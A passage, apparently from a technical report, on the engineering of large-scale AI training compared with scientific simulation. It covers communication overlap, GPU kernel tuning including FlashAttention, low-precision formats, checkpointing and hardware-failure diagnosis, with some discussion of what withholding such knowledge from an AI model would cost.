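The backward pass starts at the last layer, so that layer's gradients are ready while most of the computation is still to come. PyTorch therefore begins averaging gradients before the backward pass ends. It packs them into buckets of about 25 MB, according to *MCCL* (2026), and fills the buckets in reverse layer order because, as *PipeTransformer* (2021) explains, the gradients become ready in roughly that order.

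The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, or 3.3 of the 5 seconds in the example. The 2.8-second exchange can run almost entirely during the backward pass. The 11-second exchange takes longer than the backward pass, so the step still takes about 1.7 + 11 = 12.7 seconds, compared with 16 without overlap. The cost model in *Lagom* (2026) likewise assumes that an overlapped phase lasts as long as the longer of its communication and its computation. A faster network therefore doesn't shorten the phase once communication is the shorter of the two.

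Some waiting remains. *From promise to practice* (2024) points out that the GPUs have no gradients to send until the backward pass has filled the first bucket, and that the next forward pass needs the complete average. Exchanging the final bucket therefore always delays the next step.

Communication can also slow the computation it runs beside, since both normally use the same GPU. Meta's engineers avoided most of this slowdown by giving a training chip separate engines for messages. Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026) report in *HCCL* that collectives on this chip slow the computation by less than 0.5 percent. On Apple computers, PyTorch had no collectives for the GPU, and a program that copied each bucket of gradients to the CPU to send over the network had to let the GPU finish all its queued work first. The CPU and GPU in these computers share one memory, so the *MCCL* software has the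 CPU average the gradients in place while the GPU keeps computing.

Mesh codes overlap communication with computation in much the same way. Each process sends its edge values, updates the interior cells while the messages travel, and updates the edge cells last. In a block of 128 × 128 × 128 cells, 95 percent are interior cells that need no data from other processes. A programmer who knows this technique needs only one more fact to apply it to training, the order in which the backward pass produces gradients, and that follows from the chain rule.

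### Fusing small messages

Smaller messages let processors start sending earlier, but each all-reduce has the full latency however little data it carries. With 64 processors and a latency of 10 microseconds per round, the ring's 126 rounds add 1.26 milliseconds to each all-reduce. The table shows the effect on the exchange of 35 GB.

| Bucket size | Number of all-reduces | Total latency | Total time |
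|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 35,000 | 44 s | 47 s |
| 25 MB | 1,400 | 1.8 s | 4.5 s |
| 100 MB | 350 | 0.4 s | 3.2 s |

Only the 100 MB buckets can be sent during the 3.3 seconds of backward pass. Much larger buckets would make the processors wait again, because a final bucket of 5 GB would delay the next step by 0.4 seconds.

Shi, Chu and Li (2019) observed in *MG-WFBP* that many neural networks have many layers with little data in each, which makes sending layer by layer inefficient, and they proposed merging the messages. Uber's engineers had already found the same problem in timelines of their runs. Their library, Horovod, copies small arrays into a buffer, 64 MB by default, before each all-reduce. Sergeev and Del Balso saw gains of up to 65 percent on models with many layers, over an ordinary, untuned network.

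Simulation codes pack edge values into one block of memory for the same reason. GROMACS, a widely used program for simulating molecules, also reduces the number of messages by forwarding data. Its processes exchange edge data along one dimension at a time and pass on whatever a diagonal neighbour needs (Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues, 2025, *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange*). However, each exchange must wait for the one before it. Engineers of training runs face a similar choice between sending fewer messages and starting to send them earlier.

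### Matching traffic to fast and slow links

*Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (Anthony, Michalowicz and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for the traffic of each form of parallelism and checks the predicted volumes against runs on the Frontier supercomputer. The table applies these formulas to a 70-billion-parameter model split four ways, with 80 layers of width 8,192 and sequences of 8,192 tokens. It compares a 450 GB/s NVLink connection inside a node with a 25 GB/s link between nodes.

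| Exchange | Data per GPU | Inside a node | Between nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, per sequence | 97 GB | 0.2 s | 3.9 s |
| Data parallelism over 64 copies, per step | 69 GB | 0.15 s | 2.8 s |
| One pipeline boundary, both directions, per sequence | 0.27 GB | 0.0006 s | 0.01 s |

The tensor-parallel figure includes the extra exchanges needed when the program recomputes activations. The times support the usual rule of keeping tensor parallelism inside an NVLink domain and letting pipeline stages span nodes.

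A single all-reduce can use both kinds of link. Suppose each node has 8 GPUs and therefore holds two copies of the four-way split model. A plain ring passes through both GPUs that hold the same quarter of the model before it leaves the node, so only one of their two network links carries outgoing data. Instead, the two GPUs can first use NVLink to add their data, with each computing half of the sum. Each then averages its half, 17.5 GB, with its counterparts in the other 31 nodes, and the two exchange results over NVLink. The transfer between nodes takes 2 × (31/32) × 17.5/25, or 1.4 seconds, half as long as before.

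HPC researchers worked out such schemes well before large language models. Thakur and colleagues cite earlier collectives for computers in different cities that send more data over local connections to send less over long-distance ones. Programmers of mesh codes similarly place neighbouring blocks on the same node, so most halo messages stay within it.

### Communicating from inside kernels

Overlap is harder to arrange in tensor parallelism, because the next operation usually needs the result of the all-reduce immediately. But a GPU computes a large matrix product in small rectangular tiles, and it can send each finished tile while it works on the next. *Resource-aware Computation-Communication Overlap for multi-GPU ML Workloads* (2026) distinguishes fused kernels, which combine computing and communicating in this way, from the more common arrangement, in which separate kernels for the two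 tasks run side by side.

Sul, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelKittens*, built a small set of programming tools for writing fused kernels and worked out when they can hide communication. An m × n tile whose entries each sum K products takes 2mnK operations. If each entry takes b bytes, the GPU must send bmn bytes. With R operations per second and a link of bandwidth B, the computation lasts at least as long as the transfer when

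2mnK/R ≥ bmn/B, or K ≥ bR/(2B).

For 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100, K must be at least about 2,200. In a test of a matrix product followed by a reduce-scatter, exposed communication took 56 percent of the time at K = 1,024, 26 percent at 2,048 and less than 1 percent at 4,096. It rose again to 8 percent at 8,192, which the formula doesn't explain. The threshold also limits how finely engineers can split a layer. If a layer has a width of 32,768 between its two matrices, an eight-way split leaves K = 4,096, but a sixteen-way split leaves only 2,048.

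Their kernels ran up to 2.33 times as fast as existing ones for data and tensor parallelism, 4.08 times for sequence parallelism and 1.22 times for expert parallelism. Exposed communication, when processors wait for data, fell to as little as 1 percent of the time in the first case, 9 percent in the second and 15 percent in the third. Each kernel needed fewer than 50 lines of GPU code beyond the single-GPU version. Some hand-tuned competitors were up to 10 percent faster on particular sizes. The experiments timed individual kernels on 8 GPUs in one node, so a whole training run would gain less.

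Some of the speed comes from hardware such as Nvidia's recent NVLink switches, which can add arrays in transit. Each GPU then sends its array once and receives the total once, which is about half the traffic of a ring. Sul and colleagues used such hardware features to write collectives that ran up to 2.6 times as fast as NCCL's. They say Nvidia leaves much of the information needed for this undocumented or scattered.

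Knowledge of how to schedule communication is contingent on the hardware. A GPU's copy engine needs messages of at least 256 MB to use 80 percent of a link's bandwidth, while another unit on the same chip achieves similar efficiency with 2 KB messages. These facts concern the chip rather than how models learn, and simulation programmers need them just as much. A time step in GROMACS, a molecular dynamics program, can take as little as 100 to 200 microseconds, and starting a single kernel takes 2 to 10 microseconds. With MPI, the CPU also had to wait for the GPU before sending each message. Doijade and colleagues moved packing and sending into GPU kernels, and for small transfers they used the unit that handles small messages efficiently. GROMACS then ran up to twice as fast across nodes joined by NVLink, and up to 1.3 times as fast where slower links were also involved. A scientific AI denied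 this knowledge would be worse at simulation work.

### Filling a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism sends little data, but its stages wait for each other even on an infinitely fast network. Suppose a model has s stages and each takes time t to process one small batch, or microbatch, counting the forward and backward passes together. With m microbatches, each stage works for mt. The last stage cannot start until the first microbatch has passed through the other s − 1, and the early stages wait a corresponding time at the end for gradients to return. The whole step therefore takes (m + s − 1)t, and the idle share, known as the pipeline bubble, is

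(s − 1)/(m + s − 1).

The previous section's formula gave a batch of 512 sequences for a run on 100 billion tokens. Dividing it among 64 copies of the model leaves 8 sequences for each. With 4 stages and one sequence per microbatch, the GPUs are idle for 3/11 of the time, or 27 percent. With 32 microbatches the idle time would fall to 9 percent, but the engineer would need either a batch four times as large, which may exceed the critical batch size, or a quarter as many copies, which makes each step longer.

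Engineers can also give each GPU two separate groups of layers instead of one. Each group takes half as long, so the pipeline fills in half the time. The bubble in the example falls to 3/19, or 16 percent, but the number of transfers doubles.

Codes that simulate neutrons moving through a reactor have the same bubble of idle time. A cell's values depend on the cells upstream, so processes far downstream must wait for the calculation to reach them. Programmers divide the work into smaller blocks so that these processes can start sooner, but this requires more messages. The formula for the bubble is the same as in AI training, but the link between the number of microbatches and the quality of learning exists only in training.

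### How waiting shows in a profile

A profiler records when each kernel starts and stops. Waiting appears on the resulting timeline as a gap in the row of computing kernels, often next to a long communication kernel. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines overlap as the share of communication time during which the GPU is also computing. If communication takes 3.2 seconds and 2.4 of them coincide with computation, the overlap is 75 percent and the other 0.8 seconds are exposed. The percentage can mislead without the total communication time, because an overlap of 50 percent wastes only 0.1 seconds if communication takes 0.2 seconds.

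A late GPU can make an all-reduce long even when the network is fast, because the operation cannot finish until every GPU has joined. GPUs that arrive early show a long communication kernel and the last to arrive shows a short one, so the cause of the delay is usually on the GPU with the short kernel. Measurement can also change the schedule. Anthony and colleagues note that turning on communication logging in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, prevents overlap, so the log is good for counting messages but exaggerates the waiting. The timelines that Doijade and colleagues drew for GROMACS look much like those of a training run, with gaps where the GPU waits for an MPI message, and an engineer reads them in the same way.

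### A fixed pattern

According to *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026), a typical training step has hundreds of collectives. In a model without experts, trained on sequences of equal length, their order and sizes stay the same from step to step, so an engineer can profile a few steps, choose a schedule and use it for the whole run. Software can do part of this work. *BAGUA* (2021) describes a system that analyses a model's operations and automatically overlaps communication with computation, and Meta's HCCL prepares a complete description of each collective, including what it must wait for.

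This makes training easier to schedule than a particle simulation, whose messages keep changing, but no easier than a weather model on a fixed mesh, where each processor's neighbours and message sizes also stay the same. MPI lets such a program set up its messages once and restart them at every step. Mixture-of-experts models lose much of this advantage, because the router changes the message sizes from batch to batch. Even a fixed schedule can be hard to tune. *Lagom* points out that communications queue behind one another, so changing an early one shifts the start of all the later ones.

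Rescheduling communication does not change the mathematics of a training step, so a programmer can check a new schedule as they would check a simulation, by comparing its gradients with those of a simple, slow version. This check is not enough when engineers change the optimizer itself to communicate less often.

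## Writing and tuning GPU kernels

A GPU comes near its advertised speed only if its kernels are well written. Engineers judge a kernel against a limit they can calculate in advance.

### The roofline model

A kernel reads numbers from the GPU's main memory, computes with them and writes the results back. The GPU can move data and compute at the same time, so the slower of the two activities sets the running time. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, written in 2008 for programmers of scientific codes, put this in one formula:

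attainable speed = min(P, B × I),

where P is the chip's peak number of operations per second, B its memory bandwidth, and I the kernel's intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte it moves to or from main memory. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises along a slope and then runs flat, like a roof. Kernels under the slope are memory-bound and those under the flat part are compute-bound. The two parts meet where I = P/B.

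Nvidia's B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its tensor cores, which only multiply small matrices, and moves 7.7 trillion bytes per second to and from memory, according to Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura's *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026). The two parts of its roof therefore meet at 292 operations per byte. The table compares multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices with applying a function that performs ten operations on each entry of one such matrix. The function runs on the chip's general units, which perform 75 trillion operations per second.

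| | Matrix product | Element-wise function |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.1 trillion | 0.67 billion |
| Bytes moved | 403 million | 268 million |
| Operations per byte | 2,731 | 2.5 |
| Time for arithmetic | 489 µs | 9 µs |
| Time for memory traffic | 52 µs | 35 µs |

The function does about 1,600 times less arithmetic than the product but takes only 14 times less time. Faster arithmetic would not speed it up, and *Can Tensor Cores Benefit Memory-Bound Kernels?* (2025) concludes that tensor cores do not help such kernels.

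Most physics kernels are more like the function than the product. Williams and colleagues give 0.33 to 0.50 operations per byte for a three-dimensional stencil and 1.09 to 1.64 for a Fourier transform. A kernel needs about 4.8 operations per byte to be compute-bound on a B200 in 64-bit arithmetic. People who tune simulations therefore spend much of their effort on memory traffic.

### Four tuning steps

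The matrix product reaches 2,731 operations per byte only if the kernel reads each entry from main memory once. A simple kernel computes each output entry separately, from one row and one column. For each output entry, it reads 4n bytes and performs 2n operations. That is 0.5 operations per byte, which limits the kernel to less than 0.2 percent of the chip's peak.

Tiling is the main remedy. The B200 has 148 processors, each with its own small, fast memory. The kernel divides the output into square tiles, and each processor loads the blocks of input its tile needs and uses every number many times. A tile with b entries on a side has an intensity of b/2, or 64 for a typical 128. A cache shared by all the processors provides the rest of the required intensity. If 144 processors work on a 12 × 12 group of tiles and the cache holds the inputs they share, the intensity rises to 768.

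The kernel should also keep each tile's running totals in fast memory beside the arithmetic units and write them to main memory only once they are complete.

Fusion means doing several operations in one kernel. If the matrix kernel applies the element-wise function to each tile before writing it out, the function's 35 microseconds of traffic disappear. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *FlashAttention* that training reduces this benefit, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values. If the fused kernel has to write those values too, it saves only half the traffic.

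Finally, the kernel overlaps loads with arithmetic. While the tensor cores multiply one pair of blocks, other threads fetch the next pair.

Linear-algebra programmers worked this way long before GPUs. In the 1980s they reorganized their libraries around products of blocks to keep data in cache. In the late 1990s the ATLAS library timed many block sizes on the user's machine and kept the fastest. Williams and colleagues recommend fetching data early, which raised the usable bandwidth of one AMD machine from 11 to 15 gigabytes per second. Scientists now apply the same methods to tensor cores. *The Tensor-Core Beamformer* (2025) describes a signal-processing library that tunes its matrix kernels automatically and checks them against the roofline. The library reached 50 to 85 percent of peak on large matrices. *Do We Need Tensor Cores for Stencil Computations?* (2026) presents a roofline analysis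 of when a stencil kernel that fuses several steps should run on tensor cores.

### FlashAttention

Attention is the best-known case of kernel tuning in AI. Let Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row of d numbers for each of N tokens. Then

S = QKᵀ/√d, P = softmax(S), O = PV,

where softmax turns each row of S into positive weights that add up to 1, and O is the output. The obvious program runs three kernels. It writes the N × N matrix S to main memory, reads it back, writes P and reads that back. For 8,192 tokens and d = 128, this moves 537 megabytes and takes a B200 about 70 microseconds. The arithmetic in the two matrix products takes 15. Q, K, V and O together occupy only 8 megabytes, so anyone who draws the roofline can see that S and P should never leave the chip.

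Softmax makes this difficult. It replaces each entry x_i of a row with e^(x_i) divided by the sum of e^(x_j) over the whole row, so the kernel seems to need the complete row before it can produce any output. Programs also first subtract the row's largest entry from every exponent to prevent overflow, and finding that entry takes another pass.

Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, found the largest entry and the sum in a single pass. Their method keeps a running maximum m and a running sum s, and for each new entry x it computes

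m′ = max(m, x), s′ = s·e^(m − m′) + e^(x − m′).

For the row 1, 3, 2, the sum starts at 1 with a maximum of 1. The entry 3 raises the maximum to 3, so the old sum is multiplied by e⁻² and the new entry adds 1, giving 1.135. The entry 2 adds e⁻¹, which gives 1.503, the same result as subtracting 3 from every entry first. Two partial results combine by the same rule, so processors can handle different pieces of a row. Milakov and Gimelshein took the idea from a method that Welford published in 1962 for computing a variance in one pass. They also suggested fusing softmax with the layer before it, but expected this to be harder.

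Dao and colleagues fused the attention operations in this way. Their kernel loads a block of keys and values and a block of queries, computes the corresponding tile of S, and updates the maximum and the sum. Whenever the maximum changes, the kernel rescales the sum and the partial output by the same factor. For the backward pass, it stores only the output and these row statistics, and recomputes the tiles of S and P as needed. In a test on a GPT-2 model with an A100 GPU, this raised the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Dao and colleagues describe tiling and recomputation as well-established techniques, and cite numerical linear algebra among the fields that already counted memory traffic.

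All of this follows from the three formulas for attention and needs no knowledge of what a token is. Some details do require knowledge of transformers, the kind of network that uses attention. In a language model, attention for each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so nearly half the tiles contribute nothing and the kernel can skip them. Skipping them makes the remaining work uneven, because later tokens have more tiles. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) starts the longest jobs first, a classical scheduling rule. This made the kernel 4 to 14 percent faster on an H200, depending on how many sets of queries share the same keys and values. A user could explain both the restriction to earlier tokens and the sharing of keys and values in a sentence or two.

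On newer hardware, the bottleneck has moved to another general problem, computing exponentials. In each clock cycle, a processor on the B200 can perform 8,192 operations of matrix arithmetic but only 16 exponentials. For a tile of 256 queries and 128 keys, the matrix products and the exponentials each take 2,048 cycles. Zadouri and colleagues therefore compute 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials on the general arithmetic units. They split 2^x into a whole power of two, which only changes the exponent bits, and a fractional power, which they approximate with a polynomial. Mathematical libraries have long computed exponentials this way. Their kernel reached 71 percent of the B200's peak. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a further gain of 7 percent on average, partly from replacing the running maximum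 with a fixed shift.

### How much precision is enough

Kernels also run faster with shorter numbers. Each halving of the length from 16 bits to 4 doubles the B200's peak speed.

| Format | Significant bits | Largest relative rounding error | B200 matrix speed, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 37 |
| BF16 | 8 | 0.4% | 2,250 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 6% | 4,500 |
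| FP4 | 2 | 20% | 9,000 |

A simulation programmer can often calculate, before running a program, how large the rounding error could be. Adding k positive numbers one after another gives a relative error of at most about (k − 1)u, where u is the maximum relative rounding error of one operation. For a million numbers, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁰ in 64-bit arithmetic and 6 percent in 32-bit. If the application has to be accurate to one part in a million, only the 64-bit sum is guaranteed to be accurate enough.

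Nobody has a comparable bound for how rounding affects what a model learns. An engineer can measure how far an FP4 kernel's output is from the exact result, but a large error may be harmless, and a small one may do harm if it always pushes the gradient in the same direction. The engineer has to train a model and look at the loss. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports such a test on a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. For most of the run, the loss with Nvidia's 4-bit format stayed within 1 percent of the loss with FP8. The gap grew to slightly over 1.5 percent near the end, and switching to BF16 for the last part narrowed it.

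Small tests can't settle such questions. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) notes that researchers have tried many 4-bit methods only on small models and short runs. It compares them on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, and finds that some layers must stay in higher precision. It also finds that the arrays in the backward pass don't all benefit equally from unbiased rounding. One unbiased method rounds 2.3 up to 3 with a probability of 30 percent and down to 2 otherwise, so the errors cancel on average. Numerical analysts know such methods well, but their theory doesn't show which arrays need them. A poor choice can also make a run unstable, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces such a failure in FlashAttention.

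Low-precision formats can even change what a model learns to do. These formats cover a small range, so programs give each block of numbers a common scale. *FLAMIA* (2026) describes attention kernels in which 32 consecutive tokens share a scale. A large value in the last token can then change how the first is rounded, which leaks information about later text to a model that is supposed to predict it. An ordinary accuracy test could miss this leak. A programmer who knows that tokens must not depend on later ones could find it by reasoning, but finding out which layers tolerate four-bit precision requires experiments.

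Some people who run simulations also judge a numerical format partly by the quality of the final product. Weather models amplify tiny errors until two runs disagree completely, so forecasters evaluate a switch from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic partly by whether the forecasts are still good. But they have no reason to know the results of such tests on language models.

### High precision from low-precision units

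Scientific programmers increasingly need to know the low-precision hardware too, because chip designers have been cutting back 64-bit arithmetic. The B300, a version of the B200 with faster 4-bit arithmetic, performs 1.2 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with the B200's 37 trillion.

The Ozaki scheme, a method from 2012, computes accurate matrix products on low-precision units. Mukunoki (2025) explains in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* that these units cannot normally deliver the accuracy that science requires. The scheme splits each matrix into a sum of matrices whose entries have only a few digits. The units multiply these without rounding error, and the program adds up the results. In decimal, for example, 1,234 × 5,678 becomes four products of two-digit numbers. Full 64-bit accuracy in FP8 requires splitting each matrix into 11, which results in 121 products.

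A newer version works with remainders. To multiply 17 by 5, a program can find the remainders when the answer is divided by 9, 10 and 11, which are 4, 5 and 8. The only number below 990 with these remainders is 85. Uchino and colleagues adapted this version to FP8 and needed only 36 products. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, a B200 reached 65 trillion operations per second with FP8 and 138 trillion with 8-bit integers, both above its native 64-bit peak. The FP8 version needed 55 gigabytes of working memory to multiply matrices of about 2 gigabytes each, and it was slower than native arithmetic when the output was 1,024 × 1,024. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) shows that even 4-bit units can reproduce 8-bit integer products exactly.

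Scientific software already uses emulation. Nvidia has built it into cuBLAS, its standard linear-algebra library. cuBLAS examines the input, chooses how many bits to keep, and uses native arithmetic if emulation offers no benefit. In ecTrans, a library for weather forecasting, emulated 32-bit arithmetic made matrix products 2.4 times as fast. Nvidia's *Emulation and Mixed Precision in cuEST* describes a quantum-chemistry library that uses emulation unless the user turns it off.

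How much of science can benefit from emulation is disputed. Świrydowicz, Malaya and Wolfe (2026) argue in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* that it suits only large, dense matrix products, which make up a small part of the 64-bit work in HPC. They work for AMD, which competes with Nvidia, but the roofline model supports their argument. A stencil with 0.5 operations per byte could reach 3.9 trillion operations per second on a B200, where memory limits it. On a B300, the arithmetic units limit it to 1.2 trillion, and faster matrix products don't help. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* cites speedups of up to 13.2 times for matrix products and aims to measure hidden overhead that depends on how widely the input values vary.

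### From physics kernels to attention kernels

An assistant that can tune a physics kernel for these chips already works with tiles, fused operations, tensor cores and 8-bit formats. Attention is three lines of algebra that a user can type, so keeping the assistant from tuning an attention kernel would mean stopping it from applying the same techniques to those lines.

The best argument for removing the FlashAttention papers anyway is that an idea can be easy to follow and still take years to find. Researchers published the attention formula in 2017 and the one-pass softmax in 2018, yet FlashAttention appeared only in 2022. But a user who has heard of it can tell the AI in one sentence to process the keys in blocks and rescale the running output. General coding tools also already help with writing kernels. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports using generative AI to develop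 its kernel's code.

The results about which parts of a model tolerate 4-bit arithmetic are easier to withhold, because they come from long training runs and have little use in physics. An assistant without them could still write correct training kernels in BF16. Matrix operations would be up to four times slower on a B200 and, by Nvidia's preliminary figures, up to nearly nine times slower on Rubin, the next generation. Withholding the results would therefore make training more expensive but would not prevent it.

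## Keeping a run alive through hardware failures

In ordinary training, one broken GPU stops the whole run, because the others soon stall waiting for its data. Most supercomputer simulations stop for the same reason. Programmers in both fields limit the lost work by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state from which it can restart. Goodput is the share of paid-for machine time spent on useful training steps, and failures are one of the main things that lower it.

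### Choosing the checkpoint interval

A run that saves its state too often wastes time on saving, and one that saves too rarely loses a lot of work at each failure. Suppose that a checkpoint costs C seconds, the run saves after every T seconds of computing, and failures are M seconds apart on average. Saving takes up about C/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 seconds of work, or T/(2M) of the time. Together,

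loss = C/T + T/(2M).

The loss is smallest where its derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), is zero, which gives

T = √(2CM).

This is the Young–Daly formula, which John Young published in 1974 and John Daly refined in 2006. At the best interval, the two parts of the loss are equal and add up to √(2C/M). The formula assumes that C is much smaller than M. In *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026) derive a version for supercomputers that drops this assumption. In their version, the best interval approaches M as failures become very frequent.

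*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, the job uses about 4,000 servers and is interrupted about 9.2 times a day, so M, the mean time between interruptions, is about 2.6 hours.

| Cost of one checkpoint | Best interval | Time lost |
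|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12.5 minutes | 8% |
| 5 seconds | 5 minutes | 3.3% |
| 0.02 seconds | 19 seconds | 0.2% |

The table leaves out the time it takes to restart. Meta's job spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on effective training. The other 3 to 5 percent was 5 to 8 minutes per interruption, including saving, repeated work and the restart. If each checkpoint took 30 seconds, saving and repeated work alone would take 12.5 minutes per interruption. Even 5-second checkpoints would leave at most 3 minutes for the restart, so Meta must have made both checkpoints and restarts very fast.

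Checkpoints delay training very little when the program copies its state into the host's memory, resumes computing, and moves the copy elsewhere in the background. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this after every training step, sending backup copies to other machines in small pieces while the network is idle. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, each checkpoint delayed training by 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. Saving at every step is reasonable at Meta's failure rate, for which the best interval between such checkpoints is about 20 seconds, the same time one of Meta's steps takes at its largest scale.

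Scientists save their work in the same way. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) describes a simulation of four trillion particles on 9,000 nodes of Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each of its 625 main steps, the program saved 150 to 180 terabytes. Every node wrote to its own drives, and a background thread copied the files to shared storage while the simulation continued. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), the engineers who trained Apertus, a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, used the same formula to decide to save a checkpoint every 250 steps.

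Training is easier to protect than simulation because its checkpoints are smaller. In data parallelism every copy of the model is identical, so the program needs to save only one. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes 24 terabytes, however many GPUs train it. A simulation has different data on every node, so a job with twice as many nodes usually has twice as much to save. If all the nodes write to the same storage, doubling their number doubles C and halves M. The best interval between checkpoints stays the same, but the share of time lost doubles.

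Graziani and colleagues assume that each Frontier node saves 200 gigabytes and that the shared storage accepts 6 terabytes per second. A job on 2,000 nodes then needs 67 seconds per checkpoint, should save about once an hour, and loses about 4 percent of its time. By the same formula, a job on all 9,408 nodes would lose about 18 percent, which explains why the cosmologists wrote to local drives first.

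### How often machines fail, and why

Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions in Meta's job.

| Cause | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| GPU memory | 22.9% |
| Devices on the PCIe bus, which links GPUs, drives and network cards to the CPU | 18.0% |
| Operating-system faults and reboots | 11.4% |
| Communication timeouts | 9.0% |
| Faulty arithmetic units in a GPU | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 7.1% |
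| Maintenance of the host machine | 6.2% |
| Numerical errors, including silent data corruption (wrong results without an error signal) | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 3.0% |

Any of these could stop a simulation on the same machines. Graziani and colleagues used Frontier's logs to estimate a rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ failures per node-hour, or 0.48 per 1,000 nodes a day. At that rate, a job on the whole machine would have a failure about every 5.3 hours, and the 196-hour cosmology run would probably have had about 35.

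Frontier's rate per node is about a fifth of Meta's, but Meta's rate includes every interruption, and its servers hold eight GPUs while Frontier's nodes hold four. Counting only hardware failures at Meta and comparing rates per GPU reduces the difference to a factor of about two. Graziani and colleagues calculate that 95.7 percent of Frontier's time would be spent on useful work if every user saved at the best interval. That is close to Meta's result, though many of Frontier's jobs are much smaller.

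Other supercomputers are less reliable than Frontier. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Early User Notes and Known Issues* (2025), system faults on its Aurora machine may interrupt larger jobs as often as once an hour. The facility tells users to save a checkpoint every 15 minutes if doing so adds little overhead, and every 30 to 60 minutes otherwise. Frequent failures are not new. *Failure Data Analysis of HPC Systems* (2013) reports that the ASCI White supercomputer averaged 5 hours between failures in January 2001 and 40 hours two years later.

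Official reliability figures can make failures look much rarer than they are for a running job. The *2024 OLCF Operational Assessment Report* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) gives Frontier's mean time to interrupt as 665 hours, but that figure describes the availability of the whole machine. When a single node fails, the job running on it ends, but the machine stays in service. Anyone who put 665 hours into the Young–Daly formula would save checkpoints far too rarely.

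Engineers also stop training runs deliberately, to change the code or data. Such stops made up 17 percent of the incidents that Wan and colleagues collected from all of ByteDance's language-model training over three months. In two long runs, these changes eventually made the program 1.25 and 1.58 times as fast as at the start. ByteDance's system holds non-urgent changes until the next failure, when the run has to restart anyway, but for no more than about a day.

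### Finding the bad machine

ByteDance's ByteRobust system checks every machine while training continues. It looks for operating-system crashes every 2 seconds, missing GPUs every 10 and dead network cards every 30. Without these checks, a failure would show up only when a communication operation on the other machines timed out, by default after about 10 minutes. If a GPU is missing, ByteRobust removes the machine at once. For network problems, it usually waits for a second alert within five minutes before acting, because network links often recover on their own.

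When a run crashes and the checks do not point to a machine, ByteRobust works through a fixed sequence:

1. It tests the GPUs, then the links inside each machine, then the links between neighbouring machines, and replaces any machine that fails.
2. If every machine passes, it restarts the run, on the assumption that the fault was temporary.
3. If the run crashes again, it undoes recent changes to the training code.
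4. If that doesn't help either, it reruns a smaller version of the job on groups of machines to see which group contains the fault.

Simple remedies resolved most failures in 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing a machine flagged by the continuous checks resolved 33 percent, restarting 23 percent, and undoing code changes 9 percent. Only 1 percent required the group tests.

A hang is harder to diagnose, because the run stops advancing without any error message. ByteRobust then records which function each process is executing. Most healthy processes are waiting at the same point, so it looks for the processes stopped elsewhere and identifies the parallel group they share. In one example with 16 machines, one was stuck in an all-gather, another was waiting to send data to it, and two more were waiting to receive data. All four belonged to the same pipeline. ByteRobust removes the whole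 group without working out which member is at fault.

This usually removes healthy machines along with the faulty ones. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, a group might contain 8 machines, of which only one or two are faulty. Taking 7 healthy machines out of service for three days of testing wastes about 4,000 GPU-hours. But diagnosing the fault by hand can waste more, because the whole job sits idle. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose a hang this way, and leaving 9,600 GPUs idle for that long wastes more than 14,400 GPU-hours.

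Meta's engineers preferred to identify the exact server. Their tool first finds the collective where the job is blocked, then finds the GPUs that either never joined it or joined but made no progress. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. If a run has slowed down but not stopped, the tool looks for the GPU that spends the least time in collectives, as an engineer would when reading a profile.

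The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility gives Aurora's users similar advice on a smaller scale. It suggests a "watcher" script that checks whether a job is still writing to its log. If the job has written nothing for too long, the script records what each process was doing and stops the job.

### Restarting with spare machines

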